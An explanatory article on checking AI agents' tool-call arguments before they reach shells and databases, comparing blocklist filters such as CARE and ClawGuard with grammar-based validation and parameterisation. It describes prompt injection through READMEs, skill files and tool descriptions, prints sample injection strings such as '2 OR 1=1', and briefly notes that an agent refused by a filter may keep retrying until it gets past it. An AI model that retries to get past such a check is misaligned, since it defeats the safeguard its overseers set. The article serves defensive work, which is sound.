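# Validating or filtering model-written arguments before they reach a shell, database or other interpreter

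## How text from a model becomes a command, a query or a program

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that acts on what the model writes. The model produces only text, so it cannot open a file or query a database itself. An application has to pass some of that text to an interpreter, which is a program that reads text and acts on it as instructions. Shells, database engines, Python runtimes and web browsers are all interpreters. Developers have worried for decades about text from strangers reaching these programs, because an interpreter typically receives a single string that doesn't show which parts came from someone other than the developer. With agents, much of the text an interpreter receives comes from a model.

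### The path of a tool call

Most agents act through tool calls. A tool call is a model's request to run a named function, with arguments written as JSON, a common text format for structured data. The developer gives the model a list of tools and, for each one, a schema, which declares the fields a call may contain and the type of each. Take a tool that searches files. It has two arguments, a pattern to look for and a directory to look in. A user asks which of last year's reports mention R&D, and the model writes:

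```
{"tool": "search_files",
 "arguments": {"pattern": "R&D", "directory": "reports"}}
```

The application parses this JSON, which removes the quotation marks and leaves two plain values, `R&D` and `reports`. The values lose any protection the quotation marks gave them. A check may run next, which might only confirm that both fields exist and hold strings, or might inspect the characters or show the call to the user for approval. The application then inserts the values into a larger piece of text, such as a command line, an SQL query, a file path or a web page. The interpreter reads that text and acts on it. The application returns the result to the model as text before the model writes its next call.

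Much depends on how the values enter the command. Suppose the file search relies on `grep`, the standard Unix program for finding text in files. A developer working in Python can start such a program in two ways, and the difference, as Batchelder explains in *Shell = Maybe*, comes down to whether a shell is involved. With a shell, the developer pastes the values into a string:

```
subprocess.run(f"grep -r {pattern} {directory}", shell=True)
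```

The shell receives `grep -r R&D reports`. An ampersand ends a command and runs it in the background, so the shell starts searching the current directory for the letter R and then tries to run a program named `D` with `reports` as its argument. Few machines have such a program, so the user usually gets an error message and useless search results. This is command injection, even though nobody intended an attack, because the value `R&D` changed the structure of the command around it. An attacker could choose a value that names a program that does exist. The documentation of Python's *subprocess* module warns that untrusted input in such a string "can result in arbitrary command execution".

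The other build passes a list:

```
subprocess.run(["grep", "-r", pattern, directory])
```

Here Python gives the operating system a program name and a separate list of arguments, and no shell parses them. `grep` receives the three characters `R&D` and searches for them, as the user wanted. Python's documentation describes passing a list as generally preferred.

Passing arguments as a list avoids the shell, but `grep` still parses its own arguments and can treat a value that begins with a hyphen as an option. This is a separate problem called argument injection. On Windows, even a list may not avoid the shell. Python contributor zooba pointed out in *subprocess security considerations needs a Windows-specific exception* that Windows may start a shell by itself when the program is a `.bat` or `.cmd` file, and the arguments then go through shell parsing. Python's security reviewers concluded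 that they could not safely detect and handle this case without causing new problems, so the developer has to know what kind of file the program is.

Pasting also occurs in real software. Researchers at Akamai, an internet security company, set out to review about 300 official servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants to tools. One of these servers lets an agent query Apache Doris, an analytics database. When a model calls a tool, the server runs an internal function, `exec_query`, whose parameters include `query` and `db_name`. The server verified each user's token, assigned a clearance level and validated the query. But it did not check `db_name`, and it pasted that value onto the front of the final SQL string. The validator looked only at the first portion of the query, so SQL statements placed in `db_name`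 would run. Apache issued a patch in December 2025.

### Why a model's arguments count as untrusted

The user who searched for R&D was honest, and the model followed the instructions exactly. Even with an honest user, though, arguments need checking for more than accidents of punctuation, because text from other sources usually influences what the model writes.

Prompt injection is the best-known reason to distrust model-written arguments. Instructions hidden in content that a model reads lead it to act for an attacker. The user is the victim of such an attack, so the user's honesty doesn't prevent it. A file-search tool can expose the model to these instructions because it gives the model the contents of files. A database can receive values separately from the commands that use them. *OWASP LLM Top 10* (Respan, 2026) explains that a model instead receives the developer's instructions, the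 user's message, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls as one stream of tokens, or word fragments. *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that the security firm Cyata had found three flaws in Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, the version-control program. The server did not properly validate repository paths or sanitise the arguments it passed to Git. An attacker could exploit this without credentials or access to the machine by influencing something the assistant read, such as a README file, an issue description or a web page. Anthropic released fixes in December 2025.

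Text that a model copies into an argument can do damage even when it contains no hidden instruction. For example, a model may correctly copy the customer name O'Brien from a document into an argument. If the application then pastes the name between single quotation marks in an SQL query, the apostrophe closes the quotation early and the database parses the rest as SQL. The damage here is accidental, but a stranger who chooses the name of a file or the title of a support ticket also controls part of any argument the model copies it into, even if the model follows its instructions correctly.

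Model-written arguments can also be wrong without an attacker being involved. Some evidence on such mistakes comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (OWASP, 2026), released in early August, is the first edition to compare practitioners' votes with a record of real incidents. The record holds 7,714 incidents, of which OWASP could classify 6,639. Misinformation, which OWASP defines as wrong or misleading output that looks credible enough for a person or program to act on, ranked near the bottom in the votes but near the top in the incident record. This was the widest disagreement on the list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that once people or programs act on what a model writes, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". The incidents cover much besides tool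 calls, so they cannot establish how often mistaken arguments do damage, but they suggest that practitioners who think only about attackers are missing part of the risk.

### What OWASP recommends

The OWASP list covers the path of the tool call itself under improper output handling, which means insufficient validation and sanitisation of model output before it reaches another component. In Respan's summary, improper output handling concerns unsafe use of output, whether right or wrong, while misinformation concerns output that is wrong. The search for R&D falls under improper output handling because the application mishandled a correct answer from the model.

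In the 2026 edition this entry dropped from fifth place to tenth and last, but its scope grew to include terminals and code editors that act on control sequences embedded in text. It also now covers insecure code that coding assistants generate at scale, and programs that automatically fetch external resources referenced in a model's output, which an attacker can use to extract data. Invicti, which sells security testing, says the entry dropped because other risks became more urgent, not because this one shrank. That may well be right, but votes make up three quarters of the ranking, so an entry's place largely reflects what practitioners worry about.

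OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the previous edition, gives the fullest practical advice. Its first recommendation is to "treat the model as any other user" and to validate its responses before they reach backend functions. Anybody who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so an application that passes output straight to a function gives that person indirect use of the function. OWASP also recommends parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output, and encoding that suits the destination, such as HTML encoding for a web page or SQL escaping for a query. Web developers have heard the same advice about form fields for years.

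MITRE maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, which includes *CWE-1426*, an entry on unvalidated output from generative AI. The entry's example is a graphical interface to ChatGPT whose developers validated the model's input but did not properly validate its output, so a script in the output could run in a browser. MITRE asks analysts to look closely for an older, well-known weakness at the root of a flaw before they file it under CWE-1426. Akamai, for example, classed the Doris flaw as ordinary SQL injection.

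### Where a defence can act

Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, said in OWASP's announcement of the new edition that security must be designed on the assumption that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and must include enforceable controls around it. A developer can put these controls at several points between the model and the interpreter.

An application with a blocklist refuses certain characters or patterns and accepts everything else, while one with an allowlist accepts only what matches a list or rule. The application usually applies either check after parsing the JSON and before putting the value into a command. In the file-search tool, a blocklist might refuse any pattern that contains an ampersand or a semicolon, while an allowlist might accept only letters, digits and spaces. Either would also refuse the legitimate search for R&D. The strictest use of an allowlist is grammar-based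 validation, which accepts an argument only if all of it belongs to a precisely defined language.

Parameterisation means passing values to an interpreter separately from its instructions, so that the interpreter never parses the values as instructions. The argument list in the second build of the file search is one example. The classic example is an SQL query with placeholders, where the database receives the values separately. Parameterisation requires no judgement about whether an ampersand is dangerous. But SQL placeholders stand for values and usually can't stand for table or database names, so a parameter like `db_name` needs a different check.

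A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system calls a running program can reach. It takes effect last, while the interpreter is running, and applies regardless of what the text contains. If the file search runs in a sandbox that contains only the `reports` directory, an unintended command can read little else.

Output can also be restricted before any of these points, while the model is still writing it. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would violate a given grammar.

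### Three kinds of output

How much these defences can do depends on what the model has to write, and the parameters of `exec_query` illustrate three cases. `db_name` can be a choice from a fixed set, because the server can list its databases and accept only those names. `max_rows` is a short string that can be restricted to a few digits, perhaps with an upper limit. `query` is free-form text, which no narrow grammar can specify in advance. Programs, shell scripts and ordinary prose are also free-form text.

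The kind of argument sometimes depends on how the developer designs the tool. If the file-search tool takes any path inside a project, the directory is a short string whose form can be specified. If the developer offers a menu of folders instead, the directory becomes a choice from a fixed set, which is much easier to check. The search pattern is harder to restrict because people search for ampersands, apostrophes and scraps of code, so a rule strict enough to satisfy a security reviewer would reject legitimate searches. Passing the arguments as a list avoids this problem in the shell, because `grep` can receive the pattern as data whatever characters it contains. This approach doesn't work for a Python script written by the model, because the application runs the script so that an interpreter will treat it as instructions.

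### Permission or exclusion

Allowlists follow a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called fail-safe defaults and credited to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They reasoned that if the designer makes a mistake, a mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people soon notice, while one that excludes tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Levchenko (2017) still taught this reasoning from the original page in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to stored objects. Applied to the characters in an argument, their principle predicts how each kind of list will tend to fail, but not how often, or how many legitimate inputs, such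 as a search for "R&D", a list will reject. Their glossary also includes an ancestor of the sandbox, "confinement", which lets a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it.

Anyone who builds such a tool still has to work out whether accepting only arguments that fit a strict grammar protects better than rejecting those that contain known dangerous characters or patterns. They also need to know whether constraining an agent's structured output can replace a sandbox when part of that output is free-form text.

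## The case for filtering out known dangerous patterns

Filters are easiest to defend for shells. Many coding agents have a tool that accepts a whole shell command, because it replaces hundreds of narrower tools, such as file search. The agent can run tests, install packages or rename a folder of photos without a separate function for each task. No short grammar covers every legitimate use of such a tool, because programmers chain commands together, feed one program's output into another, and use thousands of programs that each have their own options.

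An allowlist for a shell tends to interrupt people. Salesforce's *Safe Commands* describes one for the company's Agentforce agent. The agent runs a compound command without asking only if every command in it is on the user's safe list, so `npm run build && npm test` needs both parts to be listed. Pipelines, which pass one program's output to another, and redirections, which can write output to a file, always need a person's approval. This is cautious, but much ordinary shell work consists of pipelines and redirections.

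A filter lets the model run any shell command except those known to be dangerous. Continue's *Tool Permissions*, part of the documentation for an open-source coding assistant, gives an example of a one-line rule that allows every command in Bash, a common Unix shell, except those that begin with `npm install`.

Filters are also easy to update, because the developer can respond to a new attack by adding a rule instead of redesigning the tool. cc-safety-net's *cc safety net*, the page of a small open-source filter for agents' commands, describes official rule packs for Terraform and three large cloud services. A pack can add blocks but cannot turn off the built-in protection, so a careless update may annoy users but won't expose them. Some rules also catch things that a user who approves commands by reading them would miss. For example, tirith, an open-source terminal filter, detects web addresses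 in which a Cyrillic letter replaces an identical-looking Latin one.

### What a short list catches

In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a range of checks on 220 dangerous and 329 safe shell commands. Most of the dangerous commands came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate attackers' techniques, and RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky code for agents. Nearly all the safe ones came from NL2Bash, a collection of English requests paired with shell commands.

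The simplest filter in the test used 22 text patterns to detect destructive commands and data theft. It took about a hundredth of a millisecond per command and raised no false alarms on the 329 safe commands. It caught 38 of the 220 dangerous commands (17.27%).

A developer could add this filter to an agent without drawing complaints from users, but it would let through more than four fifths of the attacks in this collection. The researchers wrote the list as a baseline, and a longer one would catch more. But adding text patterns gets difficult because the same program can be harmless or destructive depending on where it acts. For example, `rm` deletes temporary files every day, but it can also delete a home directory. A better filter has to account for both what a command does and where it does it.

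### How a filter can analyse a command

CARE, the filter that Liu and colleagues built, examines each command before the shell receives it. It receives the command and some information about the file system, but not the user's request or the model's reasoning. It first rewrites the command into a standard form, a step called canonicalisation. This removes wrappers, such as a shell command that only starts another shell, and undoes unusual quoting and simple encodings. CARE does this without running anything, and keeps the original text so that later rules can check both versions.

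CARE then parses the command into a syntax tree, which separates programs, arguments and operators. If the parser fails and the text contains high-risk words, CARE refuses the command. Otherwise it gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

- The structure score reflects how the parts are connected. An ordinary pipeline scores 0.05, while one that feeds text into another interpreter scores 1.
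- The meaning score comes from a lexicon of about 250 program names, adjusted for options and context. Reading files starts at 0, network transfers at 0.40 and changes of permission at 0.75.
- The path score depends on the files involved. Reading a file of system settings scores 0.10 and writing to one scores 0.70, whereas private keys score high either way.
- The pattern score comes from 139 rules, most of which the researchers took from public catalogues of attack techniques.

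The total is a weighted sum:

```
total = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
```

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and refuses one that scores 0.35 or more. Between those scores, it still refuses if one piece of evidence is particularly strong, such as any access to a secret file. It sends the remaining cases to a language model instructed to refuse when unsure.

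Suppose a developer uses `rsync`, a file-copying program, to send a finished build to another machine. The command scores 0.40 for its meaning as a network transfer and 0.75 for matching a pattern for copying between machines. The path and structure scores are zero, so the total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for refusal. In Liu and colleagues' example, the model classified the command as safe and it ran.

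The test gave these results:

| Check | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands stopped | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| A language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE in full | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

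CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands and stopped three of the 329 safe ones. It sent only 23 commands to the language model. The model released three of these, all harmless `rsync` transfers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Granite Guardian caught more of the dangerous commands but also stopped nearly half of the safe ones, and few people would keep such a check switched on.

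CARE also had little effect on useful work. An agent completed 57.33% of 300 harmless tasks with no guard and 57.00% with CARE. When it had up to five turns per task, it completed 65.33% either way. With a language model judging every command, completion in the five-turn test fell to 57.67%, because more turns meant more chances for a false alarm.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of CARE one at a time, using the version without the language model. Detection fell from 75.91% to 42.27% without the meaning score, to 52.73% without the path score and to 60.91% without the patterns. Removing the syntax tree and structure score reduced it only to 73.18%, although the researchers still consider parsing important for separating pipelines correctly. On these commands, knowing what programs do helped detection far more than knowing how the command was put together. However, someone has to compile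 that knowledge by hand and keep it up to date.

CARE lets unfamiliar programs run by default. Such a program scores 0.35 for meaning, which adds only 0.105 to the total, so the command runs unless something else about it looks suspicious. Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 would stop it, moving CARE from what Saltzer and Schroeder call exclusion to permission, but would also stop plain network transfers, which total 0.12. When Liu and colleagues tried the lower threshold without the language model, detection rose to 96.82% and false alarms to 23.10%.

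### Sending doubtful commands to a person

A filter can avoid this choice by asking the user. The rule evaluator in *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) can allow a call, refuse it or mark it as ambiguous. It extracts the tool or shell command, the file paths and the network addresses from each call, then checks them against a blocklist and, if nothing matches, an allowlist. Any item on the blocklist means refusal, and any item on neither list is ambiguous. The strictest verdict on any item applies to the whole call, so one forbidden path is enough to stop it. ClawGuard also treats a command as ambiguous if it appears disguised. Ambiguous calls wait for the user, and ClawGuard blocks them if the user doesn't answer in time.

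Some of ClawGuard's rules are permanent, such as those that protect stored passwords and keys. A language model writes the others from the user's request before the agent calls any tool, so no web page or file has yet had a chance to influence the model. The user can edit these rules. If the task is to summarise a blog, they might permit that site and one output folder. ClawGuard is therefore only partly a blocklist, since unfamiliar commands don't run automatically.

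The drawback is that filtering interrupts agents' work. Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard on web, operating-system and coding tasks with five models. When they refused every request for approval, the agents retained 87.4% of their original performance on average, and with up to three approvals per task they retained 95.1%. Performance fell most on web tasks, where agents retained 78.5% without approvals, compared with 94.9% on coding tasks.

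The security results should be read alongside the lower of those two averages, because the researchers again refused every request for approval in these tests. On SkillInject, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the skill files that extend an agent's abilities, the average share of attacks prevented rose from 56.67% to 86.67%. On MCPTox, which hides them in tool descriptions, it rose from 62.10% to 89.50%. A real user who is asked to approve an attack might say yes, and the study didn't fully measure how burdensome the questions would become over long use. Some successful attacks involved no suspicious call. The agent wrote a biased evaluation or deleted paragraphs from a document it was supposed to edit, and rules about commands, paths and addresses do little to stop that.

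Several products can ask the user before running a doubtful command. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, the code editor splits a chain of commands and checks each part against patterns that determine whether to refuse it, ask for confirmation or approve it. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before running a Bash command that it can't fully analyse, although a sandboxed command can run without confirmation.

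Continue's evaluator shows how much such designs depend on someone being there to approve or reject commands. According to *Continue CLI through 1.5.47 Incomplete Destructive Command Denylist*, a VulnCheck advisory on the assistant's command-line version, the evaluator splits a command into tokens and rates its risk, but blocks it outright only at the most severe rating, "disabled". This is reasonable when a person is at the keyboard, because Continue asks for approval of Bash commands by default. But VulnCheck found that when the program ran unattended, the evaluator was the only barrier to destructive commands, and its list of them was incomplete.

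According to Continue's documentation, headless mode removes any tool that would need approval, since nobody is there to give it, but VulnCheck reported in its advisory that the default policy in the code allowed Bash. Both agree that auto mode, the other unattended mode, allows Bash. A "high risk" rating is useful only if the agent then asks for approval or refuses the command, so a developer who lets the agent run unattended also has to decide what happens to doubtful commands.

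### Commands from other sources

Liu and colleagues also ran the filters on attacks from outside their main test, including 50 dangerous commands each disguised in five ways. CARE caught 90.8% of these 250 disguised commands, while the 22 patterns caught 39.2%. Canonicalisation probably explains part of CARE's lead. The underlying commands may also have been easier to catch, since the 22 patterns did more than twice as well on them as in the main test.

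The simple 22-pattern filter outperformed CARE on the test set from Exploit-DB, a public archive of code that exploits known flaws. The set contained 123 dangerous commands and 123 safe ones. The filter scored 81.52% and CARE 66.33% on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. These scores and the false-alarm rates imply that the filter caught 86 attacks and stopped two safe commands, while CARE caught 66 and stopped ten. The researchers explain that published exploits tend to repeat stock destructive phrases, which keyword matching can catch without analyzing context. A filter's detection rate depends heavily on how closely the attacks resemble its list, so neither 17% nor 76% is a fixed property of the filter.

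False alarms were also more common outside the main test. CARE stopped 8.13% to 13.04% of the safe commands in these new samples, about nine to fourteen times its original rate. The new safe commands were harder to classify than everyday ones, because 170 of the 547 in the pool used dangerous-looking words harmlessly. Even so, the evidence that filters rarely block legitimate work is stronger for short lists, which stopped at most 1.63% of these commands, than for CARE.

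The remaining test measured "realised harm", which Liu and colleagues define as the share of attack commands that the filter allows and that then run successfully in a Docker sandbox. A language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote 600 commands in response to prompts that asked for attacks. With no filter, 74.83% ran successfully. The 22 patterns reduced this only to 72.67%, while CARE without its language model reduced it to 37.33%, about half the unfiltered rate.

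Adding the language model raised realised harm to 52.50%, because the model approved commands that the fixed rules had marked as doubtful. This allowed 91 more attack commands to succeed, whereas in the main test the model had kept three harmless file transfers from being blocked. The same model had written the attacks, and the researchers suspect that this made it too lenient, although they did not test a judge from another model family.

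### Security boundary or guard against accidents

Whether CARE's 75.91% detection rate is good enough depends on what the filter is for. Liu and colleagues work through a case in which 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous. In 10,000 commands, CARE would catch about 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and miss 24, and it would also block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of the commands it blocked would be harmless, even with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

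The misses matter more if an attacker can try again. CARE missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands in that collection, or 24.09%. At that rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have about a 75% chance (1 − 0.7591⁵) of getting at least one command through.

Repeated attempts to get past CARE are not independent. An attacker who repeats an exact command should get the same answer, because CARE's rules are fixed and its language model runs at a setting meant to remove randomness. Small variations on a blocked command will often fail for the same reason as the original. But an attacker who learns from refusals can switch to the kinds of command that CARE handles badly. By the researchers' rough classification, it caught 35 of 38 commands aimed at passwords and keys but only 50 of 80 that reached outside the agent's working folder. An attacker who relies on prompt injection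 also has to get the agent's model to write each command, and a refusal may alert someone who reads the logs. CARE's true catch rate could be well above or below 75%, but a filter that misses a quarter of attacks offers little assurance against someone who can keep trying.

Liu and colleagues describe CARE as a complement to a sandbox that offers "partial risk reduction rather than complete containment". They assume that the operating system separately enforces file permissions and isolation. CARE examines one command at a time, so it cannot recognise an attack spread over several commands that each look harmless. Other gaps come from outside the list of patterns. For example, the shell may interpret a command differently from the filter, or a permitted program may have a harmful option.

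Accidents are easier to filter than deliberate attacks, because a model that deletes the wrong folder by mistake isn't trying to disguise the command, and the most destructive mistakes probably take familiar forms. cc-safety-net lets users switch off many of its rules, but not those against wiping the whole disk or the home directory. Such a rule adds almost no overhead and can prevent an irreversible loss, so it is worth having even with a sandbox, since the sandbox may contain the files the user cares about.

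The argument for using a filter to catch honest mistakes is stronger than the evidence. Liu and colleagues drew their dangerous commands mainly from simulated attacks, so their detection rates don't show how many honest mistakes a filter would stop. An agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for another way to finish its task. If the refusal doesn't make clear that the action itself is forbidden, the agent can keep trying until it gets past the filter, even with no attacker involved.

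## The case for accepting only what a grammar allows

A developer writing a filter has to work out which inputs could do harm. With a grammar, the developer instead describes the inputs a tool needs, and the application refuses everything else, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. For a file-search tool, describing a few search words is much easier than describing every string that could cause trouble in a shell.

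The fullest argument for this approach comes from language-theoretic security, or LangSec, a line of research that Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed. On their website, *The Tower of Babel*, they attribute the internet's insecurity to input checks that programmers improvise and scatter through their code.

### Input as a formal language

A formal language is a set of strings with precise rules for membership. Dates in the form 2026-10-07 make up one formal language, and valid SQL statements another. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues that a program should treat its acceptable input as a formal language and check that the whole input belongs to it before acting on any part. The developer should also keep that language as simple as the task allows.

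Simplicity matters because some languages are harder to check than others. An ordinary regular expression, the pattern notation that most programming languages offer, can check the form of a date but not whether parentheses match at any depth, because it can't count how many are open. SQL allows this kind of nesting, so checking it takes a parser. For the most complex languages, no program can give a correct answer for every input, even with more checks or testing.

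A checker can miss attacks if it is less expressive than the language it checks. Several research tools against SQL injection used the equivalent of regular expressions to model the queries an application could send, and the designers of one argued that nesting too deep for such a model didn't arise in practice. Sassaman and colleagues found four places where the grammar of the PostgreSQL database allows it. One lets a whole INSERT or DELETE statement appear in parentheses before another statement. The tools had done well on standard collections of attacks, but Sassaman and colleagues doubted that they would stop an attacker who targeted this mismatch.

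Sassaman and colleagues conclude that "computational power is privilege". A tool that accepts a richer language than its task requires gives the extra power to anyone who can influence its input.

Their argument allows for blocklists in some cases. Certain functions in C treat codes that begin with a percent sign as placeholders, and an attacker who can insert such codes may be able to read or overwrite memory. The codes follow a simple regular pattern, so a developer can write an exact rule that accepts only text without them. A blocklist can be as good as a grammar when somebody can describe the dangerous inputs completely. Developers who write shell filters have no such description, so their lists keep growing.

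The theory proves that some languages are impossible to check in full, but the researchers only "posit" that this is the cause of most insecure software. They have some practical support from a parser they built with their methods for DNP3, a complicated protocol for industrial control systems. They report that it withstood automated testing with malformed input when other implementations did not.

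### When a value changes the structure of a command

LangSec is mainly about whole inputs, but an argument usually becomes one fragment of a longer command. In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), Su and Wassermann gave what they describe as the first formal definition of command injection in web applications. They based it on the parse tree, a diagram of how a parser groups the parts of a text.

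Their example is an online shop that shows customers their saved credit cards of a chosen type. When John chooses type 2, the application sends this query:

```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts
WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2
```

The database parses the condition after WHERE roughly like this:

```
AND
├── uname = 'John'
└── cardtype = 2        the value is 2, and it fills one number node
```

Now suppose somebody sends `2 OR 1=1` as the card type. SQL groups AND before OR, so the tree has a different shape:

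```
OR
├── AND
│   ├── uname = 'John'
│   └── cardtype = 2    the value begins here
└── 1 = 1               and ends here
```

One always equals one, so the condition holds for every row and the shop displays every customer's card numbers. The application doubles each quotation mark in the input so that nobody can close a string early. This defence fails because the card type is a number, which SQL writes without quotation marks, and the attack contains none.

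Su and Wassermann's definition captures the difference between the trees. The developer first chooses a set *U* of permitted kinds of node, such as numbers and the contents of strings. A value *v* is then safe in a query if the query's parse tree contains a node *n* for which both of these hold:

```
kind(n) is in U
text(n) = v
```

The second condition means that the text under the node is exactly the value. A query is an injection attack if it parses correctly and at least one of its values isn't safe. Su and Wassermann leave out queries that fail to parse, because the database would not run them.

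In the first tree, `2` is exactly the text of a number node. In the second, the smallest node that contains all of `2 OR 1=1` also contains John's name, so no node matches the input exactly. The search for R&D fails the same test. In `grep -r R&D reports`, the shell's parser puts `R` at the end of one command and `D` at the start of the next, so no node holds exactly `R&D`.

Su and Wassermann built a program called SQLCheck to enforce the definition. The application puts a marker before and after each outside value as it assembles a query. SQLCheck parses the result with a modified SQL grammar that allows a pair of markers only around a permitted node. If the query parses, SQLCheck removes the markers and passes the query to the database; otherwise, it blocks the query.

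Su and Wassermann tested SQLCheck on five web applications, each in two programming languages, with inputs that another research group had compiled from published security advisories and other sources. SQLCheck stopped all 36,848 attacks and allowed all 7,648 legitimate requests, adding about three milliseconds per query. Su and Wassermann had already proved the method correct under their definition, so the test mainly shows that they implemented it properly. None of the attacks was written to defeat SQLCheck, and they acknowledge that an attacker who guessed the markers could have got past the version they tested.

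The definition covers only a query's structure. If someone requests John's cards by typing John's name, the query has the structure the developer intended, so the application has to check separately whether that person is John.

### A grammar for the search pattern

The file-search tool from the start has a `pattern` field. Suppose its developer decides that users mostly look for names, ordinary words and abbreviations. A suitable grammar might be:

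```
pattern = first rest*       (at most 64 characters in total)
first   = letter | digit
rest    = letter | digit | space | "&" | "'" | "-"
letter  = A to Z | a to z
digit   = 0 to 9
```

The star means "any number of these, including none". Four searches show how it works:

| Value | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `R&D` | accepted | a letter, then permitted characters |
| `O'Brien` | accepted | an apostrophe may follow the first character |
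| `-40` | refused | the first character is a hyphen |
| `Müller` | refused | `ü` is not among the letters A to Z |

A user may have a good reason to search weather records for `-40`, but `grep` would treat the value as an option for 40 lines of context around each match and take `reports` as the pattern. The rule about the first character prevents this. The developer could instead drop the rule and place `-e` before the value, which makes `grep` treat the value as a pattern even if it starts with a hyphen, but not every program has such an option.

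Refusing `Müller` is a mistake in the grammar. The grammar could accept letters from every alphabet, but Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, has two ways to write `ü`, either as a single character or as a plain `u` followed by a separate mark for the dots. A rule that accepts only letters would refuse the mark, so the application should convert the text to one standard form before checking it, and pass on the converted text. Even then, `grep` may miss files that contain the other form. Accepting every alphabet also lets in Cyrillic letters that look identical to Latin ones, which matters little in a search but a lot in a web address.

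The length limit keeps out paragraphs that a model might put into the field by mistake. The developer has to decide whether to count characters or bytes, because `ü` is one character but takes two bytes in UTF-8. A program that stores the value in a fixed amount of memory needs a limit in bytes.

The check also has to cover the whole string. In Python, `re.match` only looks for a match at the start, so it would accept `R&D` followed by anything, while `re.fullmatch` requires the entire string to match. The Apache Doris server failed in a similar way when its validator checked only the first part of a query.

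After the check, the application still holds an ordinary string. Nothing about that string tells the rest of the program that anyone has checked it, and a colleague who adds a second route to `grep` next year may forget to. The programmer Alexis King proposed a remedy in a 2019 essay, *Parse, don’t validate*: convert the text into a type of value that can only be valid. In the file-search tool it could look like this:

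```
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class SearchPattern:
    text: str

def parse_pattern(raw: str) -> SearchPattern:
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9 &'-]{0,63}", raw):
        raise ValueError("Start with a letter or digit; 64 characters at most")
    return SearchPattern(raw)
```

The function that starts `grep` then takes a `SearchPattern` instead of a string. If a programmer passes it unchecked text, a type checker reports the error before the program runs. Python doesn't enforce type declarations, and a careless programmer could still create a `SearchPattern` directly, so the protection is weaker than in a stricter language. Elm Radio's *Parse, Don't Validate* (2020), a podcast episode about the essay, contrasts this with "shotgun parsing", in which programmers spread checks through the code and hope one of them catches each bad input.

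A grammar also works better than a filter when an agent keeps trying after a refusal. Only strings the grammar allows can get through, so repeated attempts help an attacker only if the grammar already allows something harmful.

### Keeping values apart from instructions

The pattern grammar accepts `R&D`, which is safe because the developer passes the arguments to `grep` as a list. Pasting the same value into a shell string would cause command injection. The grammar only restricts which values the application accepts, so the developer also needs parameterisation to control how those values reach the interpreter.

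In the following SQL query, the question mark is a placeholder for a customer's name:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The name O'Brien causes no trouble here because, in Su and Wassermann's terms, the value can fill only one node of the parse tree. A blocklist that refuses apostrophes would reject the name but still let through `2 OR 1=1` in the card shop example.

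A placeholder protects only the query it belongs to. Su and Wassermann mention second-order attacks, in which an application stores a value and later pastes it into another query. A name stored safely can therefore do damage months later, in a report that a different programmer wrote. This is one reason to validate values even when the first query uses placeholders, and OWASP recommends doing both.

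Placeholders can't stand for column names or sort orders any more than for table names. The safest method for these is usually to let the model choose from a fixed set and to keep its text out of the query altogether:

```
ORDERS = {"newest": "created_at DESC", "oldest": "created_at ASC"}
query = "SELECT * FROM tickets ORDER BY " + ORDERS[choice]
```

The model can write `newest` or `oldest`, and the developer's own SQL goes into the query. Anything else causes an error.

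Argument lists can fail when the program is a batch file, a script of Windows commands, as Python's developers found. The Rust programming language had the same problem. According to its documentation, as summarised in Tenable's *CVE-2024-24576*, the standard library's function for starting programs passes arguments on unchanged. But Windows gives a new program one string instead of a list, so the library has to join the arguments with the right quotation marks and escape characters, and the new program has to split them again. Most Windows programs split the string by the same rules, but the command interpreter that runs batch files uses different ones.

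In April 2024, Rust's security team announced that Rust's standard library had not properly escaped arguments to batch files (Albini, 2024, *CVE-2024-24576*). An attacker who controlled an argument could run arbitrary shell commands, even though the developer had passed the arguments as a list, as recommended. The team rated the flaw critical for programs that pass untrusted arguments to batch files on Windows. Other uses were unaffected.

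Rust's developers improved the escaping in version 1.77.2 and made the function return an error when it can't escape an argument safely. MITRE's *CVE-2024-24576* warns that the new logic is deliberately cautious and may reject valid arguments. The developers thus fell back on accepting only what they could show to be safe after parameterisation had failed. They needed a second fix because Windows ignores spaces and full stops at the end of a file name. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (2024) explains that a batch file whose name ended in them could bypass the first fix. The team considered this remaining problem minor because few programs would meet the conditions.

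### Evidence from web applications

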